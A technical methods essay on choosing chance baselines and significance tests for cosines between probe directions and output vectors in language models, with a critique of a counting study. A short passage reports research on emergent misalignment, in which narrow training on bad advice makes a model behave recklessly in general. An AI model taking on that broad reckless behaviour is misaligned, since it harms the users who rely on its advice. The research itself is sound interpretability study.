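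Comparing vectors in different coordinates can also produce a chance-level result, as with early-layer probes. In *Through the Looking Glass*, scores for what one component writes and what a later component reads had a correlation of −0.02 when the first was scored in the output head's coordinates and the second in the coordinates of its own layer. For the same connections, the correlation was 0.28 when both were scored in the later component's coordinates.

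### Best matches and subspaces

The baseline rises if a researcher searches the vocabulary for the output vector closest to a probe direction instead of choosing the vector in advance. Qwen3-8B has 151,936 output vectors. The largest of V independent normal values is roughly √(2 ln V) standard deviations above the mean, which is 4.9 here, or about 4.5 after a standard correction. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between random directions has a standard deviation of about 1/√4096 = 1/64. So if the output vectors were independent, a direction with no meaning would still have a best match with a cosine of about 0.07, or an angle of 86 degrees.

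The same cosine can be surprising or ordinary, depending on how the comparison was chosen. The largest cosine in *Say What You Know*, 0.067, is far beyond chance for an answer contrast that the task fixed in advance, but it would be unremarkable as the best match in a whole vocabulary.

Real output vectors are not independent, because related tokens have similar vectors. This lowers the expected maximum, but the maximum falls slowly as the number of independent vectors decreases, and 10,000 would still give about 0.06. Even for a short list of nine independent candidates in 4,096 dimensions, the largest absolute cosine averages 0.029, more than twice the average for a single vector and close to Garcia's limit of 0.032.

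Some arguments, including the one by Sunnam and colleagues, compare a direction with a whole subspace, or one subspace with another. The angle between a direction and a k-dimensional subspace is the smallest angle between the direction and any vector in that subspace. For a random direction, the squared cosine of this angle averages k/d. The vectors for the nine digits span nine dimensions, so at d = 4,096 the typical cosine is √(9/4096) = 0.047, three times the value for a single vector.

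Two subspaces have several *principal angles*. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one and any direction in the other, and each later one is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to those already found. These angles can't exceed 90 degrees, so their average for random subspaces is below 90. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports a mean principal angle of 88.7 degrees for random subspaces of a residual stream with about 4,000 dimensions, and values near this count as nearly orthogonal. The first principal angle is smaller by chance than the mean. For two random nine-dimensional subspaces at d = 4,096, it is about 85 degrees, a cosine of about 0.08.

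For two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space, the squared cosines of the principal angles average k/d. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, used this baseline to study why training a model on narrow bad advice can make it behave badly in general. In each of four domains, Nadaf found four directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct (d = 5,120) that separate a reckless speaker from a careful one. The overlap (mean squared cosine) expected by chance between two such subspaces is 4/5,120 = 0.00078. The measured overlap across domains averaged 0.513, or 657 times as large.

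That ratio is weaker evidence than it seems, because subspaces for writing style, found in the same way, overlapped across domains at 0.801, about 1,000 times the baseline. Directions estimated from one model's hidden states easily exceed the isotropic baseline. When Nadaf compared single directions from separately trained models, the empirical baseline was 0.11, ten times the isotropic average for that dimension.

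Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for arithmetic in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*. They probed three models for quantities such as carries and digits of the answer, then compared the subspaces for pairs of concepts with 1,000 pairs of random subspaces of the same dimensions. Between 78% and 91% of the concept pairs were closer than chance. Some of this surely reflects arithmetic, since the units digit of a product depends on the same operands as the carry. But the random subspaces don't account for how the hidden states are distributed, so the comparison can't show whether concept pairs are close because they share an arithmetic quantity or because the states tend to vary in the same few directions.

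### Why real vectors are not isotropic

The isotropic baseline requires only one of the two vectors to be random. If a probe direction were equally likely to point anywhere, its cosine with the output-head vector for "4" would have a variance of 1/d, no matter how unusual that vector was. The baseline fails because probes and encoding directions come from hidden states, which vary far more in some directions than in others.

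Suppose that the directions estimated from hidden states are equally likely to point anywhere within a k-dimensional subspace, and that a fraction f of an output vector's squared length lies in that subspace. The mean squared cosine between a direction and the output vector is then f/k. With k = 100 and d = 4,096, an output vector with its proportional share in the subspace (f = 100/4096) gives a typical (root-mean-square) cosine of 0.0156, the same as in the isotropic case. The typical cosine is 0.071 if f is 0.5 and 0.007 if f is 0.005. The cosine expected by chance can therefore be well above or below the isotropic value, depending on how much of the output vector lies in the subspace.

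Models differ greatly in how concentrated their activation variance is. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) measures this with the *participation ratio*, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the eigenvalues of the activation covariance. The ratio is 1 when a single direction carries all the variance and d, the full dimension, when all directions carry equal shares. At the final layer, it was 1.4 for GPT-2 small and 1.17 for GPT-2 medium. For three models from the Pythia and Qwen families it was 23, 31 and 113, which are still small fractions of d.

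A direction can have high variance without being important. When the same study kept only the 32 directions of greatest variance in GPT-2's final states, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 29.3 to 269. The variance often comes from a few coordinates with unusually large values, which Timkey and van Schijndel named rogue dimensions in 2021. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) describes their finding that these coordinates dominate cosine similarity and that rescaling every coordinate to the same variance corrects the problem.

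Output vectors are uneven in a different way. In 2019, Gao and colleagues found that they occupy a narrow cone, so almost all pairs have positive cosines. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) summarises later work that found instead that the vectors are spread almost evenly around their centre, but the centre has shifted away from the origin.

The likely cause is the optimiser. At each training step, the output vector of the correct next token moves towards the hidden state, and all the others move away from it in proportion to their predicted probabilities. Since the probabilities add up to one, these movements sum to zero, so plain gradient descent leaves the average output vector unchanged. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales each update according to the size of earlier gradients. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) points out that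 the updates then need not sum to zero, so all the output vectors can drift together in one direction.

The size of the shared component varies between models, so one model's baseline can't simply stand in for another's. *Representational Capacity* compared token vectors in dozens of models and found two groups. In one group, average pairwise cosines ranged from about 0.1 to 0.9, and nearly all the models used the same matrix for input and output. In the other, the cosines clustered tightly around zero. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B had about 60 times as much anisotropy as the next most anisotropic of the six large models it examined.

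Related tokens also form clusters. "Cat", "cat" and "cats" have similar vectors, and some tokens are the nearest neighbour of ten or more others. The cosines between the nine digits average 0.735. In a random vocabulary of Qwen3-8B's size, the closest of the 11.5 billion pairs would have a cosine of about 0.10, by a result of Cai and colleagues on extreme angles. Spaces, line breaks and common punctuation marks also have cosines above 0.50 with the digits' average vector.

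The nine cosines between a probe direction and the digits' output vectors are therefore strongly correlated. For a random direction, the correlation between its cosines with two output vectors equals the cosine between those vectors. If every pair of digit vectors has a cosine of 0.735, the average of the nine signed cosines has 76% of the variance of a single one, about the same as an average of 1.3 independent cosines. It would have 11% if the digit vectors were perpendicular.

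Subtracting the digits' average vector removes their shared component, but it also moves the baseline cosine between them below zero. Three vectors of equal length that sum to zero are 120 degrees apart, and n such vectors have an average pairwise cosine of −1/(n − 1). For nine centred digits this is −0.125, so a negative cosine between "3" and "8" after centring doesn't indicate that the model represents them as opposites.

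### Choosing a baseline

Each possible baseline keeps some features of the real model and randomises others.

| Baseline | What it replaces | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | The probe direction, with one that can point anywhere | Is the cosine larger than d dimensions alone would produce? |
| Directions from the activation covariance | The probe direction, with one along which hidden states tend to vary | Is the count closer to the digits than other variation in the states? |
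| Random tokens' vectors | The digits' output vectors | Is the probe direction closer to digits than to the rest of the vocabulary? |
| Random token contrasts | The answer contrast | Does the probe direction separate these answers better than two arbitrary tokens? |
| Shuffled-label probes | The match between hidden states and counts | Does the cosine depend on the count, or only on the states and the fitting method? |
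| True eigenvalues, random axes | The directions of a covariance matrix, but not its variances | Does it matter which directions have high variance, or only how unequal the variances are? |

*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) studies how strongly a model reacts to changes in its hidden states. Earlier studies had compared meaningful changes with isotropic ones. The paper instead compares them with the difference between two real states, or between two artificial states generated with the covariance of real ones. These differences follow directions in which the model's states actually vary, so they make a more demanding comparison.

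Using random tokens' vectors as a baseline accounts for the component that token vectors share. If a probe direction has a cosine of 0.05 with every digit, that is more than three standard deviations above the isotropic mean, but if it also has a cosine of 0.05 with most other tokens, it only points towards the centre of the vocabulary. Random token contrasts, which are differences between two tokens' vectors, remove the shared component and suit questions about which answer scores higher. For contrasts between digits, the better baseline is probably contrasts between tokens of one kind, such as two letters, rather than between a punctuation mark and a surname, because digits' vectors lie so close together.

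Shuffling the labels preserves the most of the original experiment, because the researcher reruns the whole procedure on the same hidden states with only the order of the labels randomized. The resulting baseline depends on how the procedure finds its direction. With shuffled labels, Cov(x, y) contains only sampling noise, which is larger along directions where the states vary more. A difference between mean states therefore tends to point along high-variance directions. A ridge probe divides the noise along each eigenvector of Σ by that eigenvector's variance plus α/n, so its weights are largest where the variance is close to α/n, and those directions may carry very little of the total variance. A baseline computed for one method therefore can't be used for the other, even when the states and shuffled labels are the same.

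Shuffling can also leave too much of the original direction in place. *SteerCheck* (2026), an audit of methods that steer models by adding directions to their hidden states, compares three baselines: isotropic directions, directions within the eight dimensions of greatest variance, and averages of paired differences with randomly flipped signs. *SteerCheck* describes sign flipping as the baseline expected to be strongest, but warns that the resulting directions may still be aligned with the real one.

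Randomly flipping the signs of paired differences can produce a direction similar to the real one, because the differences usually have a common part. Suppose each difference is the same vector plus independent noise of equal length. Flipping the signs cancels most of the common vector, but averaging shrinks the noise by about as much. When the signs are out of balance by one standard deviation, the shuffled direction has an absolute cosine of about 0.71 with the real one, regardless of the number of pairs. A real direction that exceeds this shuffled baseline only slightly may therefore still carry a strong signal.

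Acharya and colleagues used the last baseline in the table as their control when they tested the causal inner product. Their study of where concept directions lie also shows how much the choice of baseline can change a result.

### Concept directions in the low-variance tail

Acharya and colleagues examined 17 base models with up to 14 billion parameters. They used 27 word-level concepts, including verb forms, grammatical changes, translations and relations between meanings. Each concept was represented by 4 to 228 word pairs. They computed a concept's direction by averaging, over its pairs, the difference between the two words' final-layer states.

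They then compared these directions with the output vectors. The second moment of the output vectors is M, the average of uuᵀ over tokens. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalue λ of each is the mean squared dot product of the output vectors with that direction. Directions with large eigenvalues form the head of the spectrum, and those with small eigenvalues form the tail. They call M a covariance without subtracting the mean, but subtracting it made little difference.

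Their main measure is the *Gini deviation*. To compute it, they order the eigenvectors from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest and plot the cumulative share of a direction's squared length against the cumulative share of the eigenvalues. The Gini deviation is the signed area between this curve and the diagonal, so a negative value means the direction lies more in the tail than the output vectors do.

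Random directions score below zero on this measure. Suppose two eigenvectors account for 80% and 20% of the total. A random direction has, on average, half its squared length along each. The curve therefore passes through (0.8, 0.5), below the diagonal, and the Gini deviation is −0.15. In the real models, random directions scored between −0.16 and −0.28.

The concept directions averaged −0.282, and all 17 models had negative averages. The value expected by chance is not zero, so the small p-value against zero (p = 3.8 × 10⁻⁹) does not show that concept directions differ from random ones. Compared with random directions in the same model, the average difference was −0.082, so chance accounts for roughly 70% of the −0.282. Concept directions lay further into the tail than random ones in all nine Qwen models but in only four of the other eight. The exceptions were the two Llama 3.2 models, Mistral-7B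 and OLMoE.

Several checks support the basic pattern. Fifteen further sets of word pairs averaged −0.278, and eight ways of computing M gave between −0.27 and −0.37. Sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of directions from hidden states without taking differences, gave averages from −0.19 to −0.28. These figures are all measured from the diagonal, however, and the evidence that linear probe weights in particular favour the tail is weak. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probes averaged −0.185, close to the −0.175 for random directions, while differences of means averaged −0.272.

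Contrasts between the output vectors of the same word pairs lie towards the head instead. Their Gini deviation averaged about +0.07 in four models, compared with −0.10 for contrasts between random tokens. The difference between the two kinds of direction develops inside the network. Concept directions averaged −0.009 in the input embeddings, −0.171 after the first layer and −0.277 at the end.

Directions in the tail have small dot products with output vectors almost by definition. For a direction v of length 1, let Eⱼ be the share of its squared length along eigenvector j. The mean squared dot product of v with all the output vectors is

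vᵀMv = Σ λⱼEⱼ

For a random direction, each share averages 1/d, so the sum averages the mean eigenvalue. For a direction in the tail, the large shares multiply small eigenvalues, so the sum is lower.

In eight models for which Acharya and colleagues give the figures, the bottom tenth of the eigenvectors held 1.5 to 2.6% of the total. A direction spread evenly over that tenth would have a mean squared dot product 15 to 26% as large as a random direction's, so its typical dot product, the square root, would be 39 to 51% of the chance value. If output vectors have similar lengths, the typical cosine at d = 4,096 would fall from 0.0156 to between 0.006 and 0.008. The top tenth held 26 to 40% of the total, so a direction spread evenly over it would have a typical cosine 1.6 to 2 times the chance value.

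A below-chance cosine between a probe direction and the digits could therefore have a general cause. A direction in the tail would be unusually close to perpendicular to most output vectors, including those for names and punctuation, and this could happen whether the model counted well or badly. In Qwen3-8B, on average, half of a concept direction's squared length lay along eigenvectors that together held less than 0.1% of the total. For random directions, the corresponding figure was 22%. Garcia's late-layer ridge probes in this model had cosines only slightly below those of random directions, so there is hardly any shortfall to explain. Even a much larger shortfall would not by itself indicate a defect specific to counting.

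Xu's experiments suggest that directions in the tail can still affect the output, since small changes along the least amplified directions had outsized effects on predictions. A mean over the vocabulary is also weak evidence about nine particular tokens, whose vectors may have more or less of their length in the tail than most.

A more suitable baseline would keep the probe direction's position in the spectrum. A researcher can build one by writing the direction in terms of the eigenvectors of M and flipping the sign of each component at random. Every resulting direction has the same shares Eⱼ as the original, and therefore the same mean squared dot product with the vocabulary. If the digits' cosines with the real probe are unusually small compared with their cosines with these directions, the spectrum can't explain the difference.

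## Permutation tests, bootstrap intervals and equivalence tests

A researcher can turn a baseline into a significance test by calculating how often chance alone would give a result as extreme as the measured one. In Garcia's main comparison, the probe directions had a mean absolute cosine of 0.016 with the output vectors for numbers (bootstrap interval 0.015 to 0.016), while random directions gave 0.013 ± 0.011. A test of the difference gave p = 0.79, and Garcia also reports an equivalence test. The bootstrap interval excludes the random mean, but the test found no significant difference. Whether these results conflict depends on what each method shuffles or resamples.

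### Permutation tests

A permutation test shuffles one part of the data to break one relationship, recomputes the statistic, and repeats this many times. If b of m shuffles give a value at least as extreme as the one from the unshuffled data, then p = (b + 1)/(m + 1). With 200 shuffles, p can't be smaller than 1/201, or about 0.005. Nadaf therefore describes a p of 10⁻⁴ from 10,000 permutations as the limit of the test's resolution rather than an estimate.

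The most common permutation test shuffles the labels and fits a new probe to them. For example, three prompts with counts of 3, 7 and 5 might receive the labels 5, 3 and 7. The null hypothesis is that the hidden states have no relation to the counts. Garcia fitted 200 probes to shuffled labels. Their R² averaged −0.042, slightly worse than always guessing the mean, and never exceeded 0.045, compared with 0.990 for the real labels. This is strong evidence that the count is decodable, but it isn't evidence about readout, because the test doesn't use the output vectors. To test alignment, a researcher would have to compute each shuffled probe's cosines with the digits' output vectors and compare them with the real probe's.

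Kumar and colleagues tested decodability and overlap separately in their study of arithmetic. To test decodability, they shuffled the labels 1,000 times and kept only the probe directions that explained more variation than 99% of the shuffled ones. To test whether two concepts overlapped, they compared the concepts' subspaces with pairs of random subspaces. The smallest angle between the concepts' subspaces had to be more than 10 degrees below the 5th percentile for random pairs. They also corrected for the large number of pairs tested, since some would pass by chance.

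Label shuffling can also supply a chance value that would be hard to guess. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of errors in medical language models, computed a direction for each type of error and measured, as a ratio, how much of it was specific to that type. The ratio averaged 0.119, whereas across 10,000 shuffles of the error labels it averaged 0.370 and never fell as low as 0.119. The observed ratio is clearly below chance, but a reader who assumed that unrelated directions would give a ratio of 1 would greatly overestimate the difference.

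Another permutation test keeps the probe and the nine output vectors fixed and shuffles which digit is assigned to each vector. The null hypothesis is that the cosines are unrelated to the digits' numerical order. The mean absolute cosine is the same for every assignment, so the test statistic should be the slope of the signed cosines from "1" to "9". Nine vectors have 362,880 possible orders, so if the cosines rise at every step, the one-sided p-value is 1/362,880.

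This test is less reliable if neighbouring digits have similar output vectors. Any direction will then tend to have similar cosines with the vectors of neighbouring digits, so even a random direction may show a smooth rise or fall. The researcher should therefore also compute the slope for random directions and check that the probe's is steeper.

Comparing the probe direction with randomly drawn directions tests the hypothesis that it is equally likely to point anywhere. This test preserves the similarities among the digits' vectors but does not account for the prompts, the hidden states or the fitting procedure, so a significant result may be unrelated to the count.

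Comparison with random directions also can't reveal overfitting, because random directions aren't fitted to data. In the medical study, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, removing three fitted directions out of 4,096 dimensions reduced a classifier's accuracy from 51.4% to 25.8%, while removing random directions had no effect. But when the study fitted the directions on one part of the data and tested them on another, accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points.

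A cosine can be significantly above chance and also significantly below 1. *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) fits a direction in each of two languages, then uses one permutation test for whether the directions are aligned beyond chance and another for whether they differ. Both tests could be significant for a cosine of 0.5. Similarly, showing that a count probe is far from perfectly aligned with the digits doesn't show that it has no alignment with them.

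### What a bootstrap resamples

A bootstrap draws a new sample of the same size from the original data, with replacement, and recomputes the statistic. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form an interval. As with permutation, the interval's meaning depends on which units are resampled.

Resampling prompts and refitting the probe each time shows how much the cosine would change with a different set of prompts. A resample of 800 prompts contains about 506 distinct ones on average, so these probes are somewhat noisier than the original. If cross-validation is used to choose the ridge penalty, copies of the same prompt must stay in the same fold, or the probe will be partly tested on prompts it was trained on.

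Nadaf treats each unique prompt as one unit, however many answers the model generates for it, because answers to the same prompt are correlated. Prompts from the same template can be correlated too, so a claim about new templates requires resampling whole templates. A bootstrap can also account for several sources of variation at once. *Learned but Not Read* (2026), which compares models that predict where people look in an image, resamples training seeds and test images jointly, 20,000 times.

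A claim about one trained model doesn't require resampling the output vectors, because their values are fixed and "1" to "9" are all the nonzero digits, not a sample of them.

Another approach treats each layer-token pair as a data point and resamples the pairs. The intervals are narrow because there are hundreds of pairs, but the pairs are far from independent. All the cosines at a given layer involve the same probe. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, and their probes are fitted to the same prompts. Resampling pairs also keeps the probes fixed, so the interval ignores noise in the probes.

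The similarity of the digits' output vectors adds to the dependence. If n values have the same variance and every pair has correlation ρ, their mean is about as informative as the mean of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent values. For the nine signed cosines, ρ = 0.735, so the equivalent number of independent values is only 1.3. Taking absolute values reduces the correlation to about 0.50, which raises that number to about 1.8.

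One of Garcia's other tests seems to have this problem. The mean absolute cosine was 0.0152 for prompts in Qwen3-8B's chat format and 0.0101 for plain prompts, and the chat value was higher at 29 of 37 layers (counting the input embeddings as a layer). Garcia reports p < 0.0001 from a sign test, but if either format were equally likely to have the higher value at each layer, the two-sided p-value for a 29–8 split would be 0.0008. The smaller reported value suggests that the test counted more than 37 cells. Even 0.0008 is too low, because the calculation treats 37 similar layers as independent.

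The mean of absolute cosines is never negative, so an interval for it will lie above zero even if the probe has no alignment. Such an interval has to be compared with a baseline computed in the same way.

Bootstrapping also inflates absolute cosines. Suppose the true cosine is zero and noise in the probe gives the estimate a standard deviation of 0.010. The absolute value of the estimate then averages 0.008. Each resample adds more noise, so the absolute values of the bootstrap cosines average 0.011. Signed cosines avoid both problems, and they are meaningful here because the probe's prediction rises with the count, which fixes its sign.

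### Noise in the probe direction

A probe fitted on a limited number of prompts points partly in the direction it would have with unlimited data and partly in a random direction. This random component usually shrinks the probe's expected cosine with an output vector.

Let the fitted probe be w + e, where w is the noise-free direction and e is noise that is nearly perpendicular to both w and u. The noise adds little on average to the dot product with u, but it makes the probe longer. The expected cosine with u is therefore the true one multiplied by |w|/√(|w|² + |e|²). For two probes fitted on separate prompts, the noise terms are independent, and the expected cosine between the probes is

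r = |w|²/(|w|² + |e|²)

This is the square of the factor that reduces the cosine with u, so dividing the observed cosine by √r estimates the noise-free value. If probes fitted on disjoint halves of the prompts have a cosine of r = 0.25 with each other and an average cosine of 0.010 with a digit contrast, the estimate is 0.010/0.5 = 0.020.

The value of r applies to probes fitted on half the prompts. If doubling the number of prompts halves the noise variance, the corresponding value for a probe fitted on all the prompts is 2r/(1 + r), which is 0.4 in this example. This formula is only approximate for ridge probes with fewer prompts than dimensions.

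The correction works for signed cosines but can mislead when applied to absolute ones. An absolute cosine of 0.0125, the chance average in 4,096 dimensions, would become 0.025 after division by 0.5, even though it doesn't indicate real alignment. Dividing by 0.5 also doubles the margin of error.

Probe accuracy is a poor guide to r. When hidden states have many correlated coordinates, different weights can produce almost the same predictions, so two probes may both reach an R² of 0.99 while pointing in quite different directions.

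For the difference between two mean states, Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, gives the expected agreement between halves as

r ≈ 1/(1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ²/d

Here n is the number of prompts in each class, and ρ is the distance between the class means divided by the within-class standard deviation of a single coordinate. With n = 512, d = 4,096 and ρ = 10, the formula gives 0.758, which matches simulations. Lowering ρ to 3 reduces this to 0.22. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, ρ between harmful and harmless prompts was 33 to 61, so with 256 prompts per class, the directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.978 to 0.994.

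Varshney used split-half agreement to test whether a model's refusal direction survives quantization, which saves memory by storing weights with fewer bits. The direction from the 4-bit model had a cosine of 0.9647 with the original. Within the 4-bit model, directions from disjoint halves of the prompts had an average cosine of 0.9803, with a standard deviation of 0.0052 across 200 random splits. The direction had therefore moved by more than estimation noise could explain. Varshney used the standard deviation rather than the much smaller standard error of the mean because the splits reuse the same prompts. The split-half baseline had to come from the 4-bit model because quantization can make the estimate noisier. For the same reason, comparing probe cosines between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B requires a separate r for each model.

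When both directions are estimates, the correction divides their cosine by √(r₁r₂). Most of the steering vectors in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) had split-half cosines of at least 0.91, but some image vectors for emotions and spatial relations had values between 0.45 and 0.84. If r is 0.91 for a text vector and 0.45 for an image vector, their expected cosine is at most about 0.64, even when the underlying directions are identical.

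A ridge probe also always lies in the span of its centred training states, because a component of w perpendicular to them would increase the penalty without changing any prediction on the training prompts. With 800 prompts, this span has at most 800 of the 4,096 dimensions. A vector unrelated to the training states has on average at most 800/4096 = 19.5% of its squared length in the span, so its cosine with the probe can't exceed about √0.195 = 0.44, however well the probe predicts the count.

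With 800 prompts, the same ceiling would be about 0.40 in Qwen3-14B and 0.88 in Pythia-410M. Output vectors may be related to hidden states, so a researcher should compute the ceiling for each digit by projecting its vector onto the span. The ceiling alone can't explain Garcia's small cosines, since 0.016 is only about 4% of 0.44.

### Equivalence tests

A p-value of 0.79 means that if there were no real difference, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one 79% of the time. It doesn't mean that there is probably no difference. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes this point about claims that compression leaves a model's accuracy unchanged, since no difference is detectable with a small enough evaluation.

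Garcia's p-value almost certainly comes from a normal approximation. The mean cosine of 0.016 is 0.27 standard deviations above the chance mean of 0.013 (SD 0.011), and a normal variable falls at least that far from its mean 79% of the time. To reach p < 0.05, the mean cosine would have had to exceed 0.013 + 1.96 × 0.011 = 0.035. Even a mean at Garcia's stated limit of 0.032 would have given p = 0.08, and a mean of zero would have given p = 0.24, so the test could not have distinguished any mean between zero and that limit from chance.

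In the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST), the null hypothesis is that the difference is large enough to matter, rather than that there is no difference. The researcher chooses a margin m, the largest difference that would be unimportant. One test is of the hypothesis that the true difference is −m or lower, and the other is of the hypothesis that it is +m or higher. If both hypotheses are rejected at the 5% level, the researcher can claim that the true difference lies within the margin. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −m and +m. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves out 5% at one end.

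*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) used TOST to compare linear and nonlinear probes across ten models, with a margin of ±0.03 on a correlation measure. If the average difference in such a study were 0.010, with a standard error of 0.005, the 90% interval would run from 0.001 to 0.019. The difference would be distinguishable from zero at that level but would still pass the equivalence test, because the whole interval would lie within the margin.

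The result of an equivalence test depends on the margin, so the researcher should choose it before seeing the data. *Learned but Not Read* sets its margins at 20% of the improvement another method achieved, but calls them exploratory because that improvement was measured on the same test set. Varshney ran no equivalence test and so reports only that 8-bit quantization caused "no detected movement", even though the cosine was 0.9999.

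For the counting question, a sensible margin is the largest cosine that couldn't change an answer. Suppose each extra item moves the final normalised state by 20 units in the encoding direction, and the contrast between two digits' output vectors has length 1.06. The gap between the two logits then changes by 20 × 1.06 × c ≈ 21c per item, where c is the cosine between the encoding direction and the contrast. If the wrong digit leads by 0.5, a cosine of 0.024 is enough to reverse the order after one extra item. Over the eight steps from one item to nine, 0.003 is enough. The margin therefore depends on how far the state moves and how close the digits' logits are, both of which can be measured.

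A margin on the cosine between ridge weights and individual digit vectors can't serve the same purpose, however narrow, because that cosine doesn't determine how the logits change with the count. It would be simpler to test directly whether the logit gap changes by less than, say, 0.05 per extra item.

Equivalence to a random direction also does not imply zero effect. A typical random direction has an absolute cosine of 0.0125 with a digit contrast. Under the same assumptions, that would change the logit gap by 0.27 per item and by 2.1 from one item to nine, which would multiply the relative odds of the two digits by eight. Garcia's plain-language account of the study moves from "essentially indistinguishable from random" to a direction that the output mechanism "literally cannot see", which does not follow.

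### Garcia's figures reconsidered

The same data can give both a narrow interval and a high p-value because the two measure different kinds of uncertainty. The p-value compares the mean of 0.016 with the spread of individual random values, 0.011. The interval shows how precisely the mean over many cells is estimated. If the 720 cells (36 layers × 20 numbers) also have a standard deviation of 0.011, the interval is about ±0.0008, close to the reported width. The difference from random is then about seven standard errors.

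Neither the p-value nor the bootstrap interval suits the data, because the p-value treats an average over many cells as a single random cosine and the bootstrap treats the cells as independent. For one random direction in 4,096 dimensions, the mean absolute cosine with nine digit vectors as similar as Qwen3-8B's has an expected value of 0.0125 and a standard deviation of 0.007. Garcia found the same spread (0.012 ± 0.007) for random directions in a separate task, where the model had to find the largest number in a passage. The observed 0.016 would be half a standard deviation above the expected value if the probes at all layers pointed in the same direction, and three standard deviations above it if the 36 layers had independent directions. The excess is significant at the 5% level if the layers are equivalent to at least about 16 independent directions.

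A permutation test avoids estimating that number. In each round, the researcher shuffles the counts once, refits the probes at every layer on those same shuffled counts, and averages all the absolute cosines as in the real analysis. Each round gives one value that the overall average could take by chance, and it preserves the dependence among layers and digits.

The equivalence test has the same ambiguity. If we take the interval of 0.015 to 0.016 at face value, the difference from the random mean is 0.002 to 0.003, which is small enough to establish equivalence with a margin of 0.005 but not with one of 0.002. With the standard deviation behind the p-value, the 90% interval for the difference would run from −0.015 to 0.021, so equivalence would require a margin larger than the random mean.

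It also matters which vectors go into the average. Garcia describes the numbers 10 to 20 as two-token outputs in Qwen3-8B, so the output head has no single vector for "14", and any comparison that extends to 20 needs a substitute. If the substitute were the first digit's vector, the vector for "1" would appear eleven times among the twenty numbers and the vector for "2" twice. The repeated values would add no information, but a bootstrap over cells would still count them.

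An average of absolute cosines can also miss alignment that a better-chosen statistic detects. In the largest-number task, the probe's mean absolute cosine with the digits' output vectors was 0.019, and Garcia found no significant difference from random directions (p = 0.17). But the same probe had a cosine of 0.088 with the direction along which those vectors best follow numerical order, more than five standard deviations above chance. This probe was less accurate than the counting probes, with an R² of 0.757, so the result may not apply to them.

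For Qwen3-14B, Garcia summarises the result as an absolute cosine of 0.011, "0.57× the random-direction baseline", and infers that the misalignment worsens with scale. But 0.011 is the average expected by chance for that model, and the ratio of 0.57 belongs to a different figure, 0.006. A single random direction would have an absolute cosine below 0.006 with a given output vector about a third of the time. To be unusually small at the 5% level, the absolute cosine would have to be below 0.0009.

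The corresponding cosine for Qwen3-8B is 0.027, or 2.2 times its baseline, so the ratio to baseline falls by a factor of 3.9, from 2.2 to 0.57. If both cosines came from random directions, one in each model, these ratios would differ by at least that factor, in either direction, about 32% of the time.

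## Measured cosines and whether they track what models answer

If near-orthogonality explained wrong answers, cosines between probe directions and output vectors would be larger where models answer well. Most available measurements come from Garcia's study, and *Say What You Know* adds eight tasks on images and video.

| Source and task | Model and layer | Probe | Compared with | Cosine (absolute) | Model's own answers |
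|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia, synthetic counting | Qwen3-8B, all layers | Ridge | Single number vectors | 0.016 on average, at most 0.032 | 13.7% right, one step, digits only |
| Garcia, same task | Qwen3-8B, layers 31–35 | Ridge; LDA; difference of means; PCA | Single vectors | 0.011; 0.016; 0.038; 0.040 | As above |
| Garcia, same task | Qwen3-14B, ten layers from 0 to 39 | Ridge | Single digit vectors | 0.004 to 0.025 | 24.5% right, one step |
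| Garcia, plain and chat formats | Qwen3-8B, all layers | Ridge | Single digit vectors | 0.0101 plain; 0.0152 chat | 48.8% plain; 65.5% chat |
| Garcia, natural-language counting | Qwen3-8B, all layers | Ridge | Single digit vectors | 0.015 | 88.7% right, up to 15 tokens |
| Garcia, the model's next token | Qwen3-8B | Probe for the predicted token | Single vectors | 0.115 | The label is the model's own output |
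| Garcia, MMLU exam questions | Qwen3-8B | Probe for the right letter | Single vectors for A to D | 0.31 to 0.48 | 70.2% right |
| *Say What You Know*, eight yes-or-no tasks | Qwen3.5-9B, last layer | Linear classifier | Answer contrast | 0.022 to 0.067 | AUC 0.729 to 0.904 |
| Sunnam and colleagues, counting | Six models, up to the final layer | Count subspace | Single digit vectors | Described as orthogonal | Frequent errors |

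In the second row, linear discriminant analysis (LDA) gives a cosine close to that of ridge regression. Both methods give little weight to directions in which the states vary for reasons unrelated to the count. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance, gives about three times the value for random directions, as does the difference of means. The PCA result suggests that high-variance directions in these layers tend to have larger cosines with the digits' output-head vectors, whatever those directions encode. The same tendency may explain the 0.038 for the difference of means.

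### Positive controls

A probe can align with output vectors even in 4,096 dimensions. Garcia tested this with a probe for the token that the model was about to output. Its absolute cosine with the output vectors was 0.115, compared with 0.035 for the count probe. (Garcia also gives the pair as 0.100 and 0.032.) For a random direction, 0.115 would be more than seven standard deviations from zero. The count probe's low cosines therefore need an explanation beyond the size of the space.

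The same control also indicates what cosine to expect when readout is complete. A probe on the final state could solve this task perfectly by copying the output head, yet the fitted probe was about 83 degrees from the output vectors. Correlated coordinates and a limited number of prompts can both produce such an angle, and a probe at an earlier layer would be even less likely to match. The baseline for a count probe's cosine is therefore near 0.1, and 0.035 is about a third of that.

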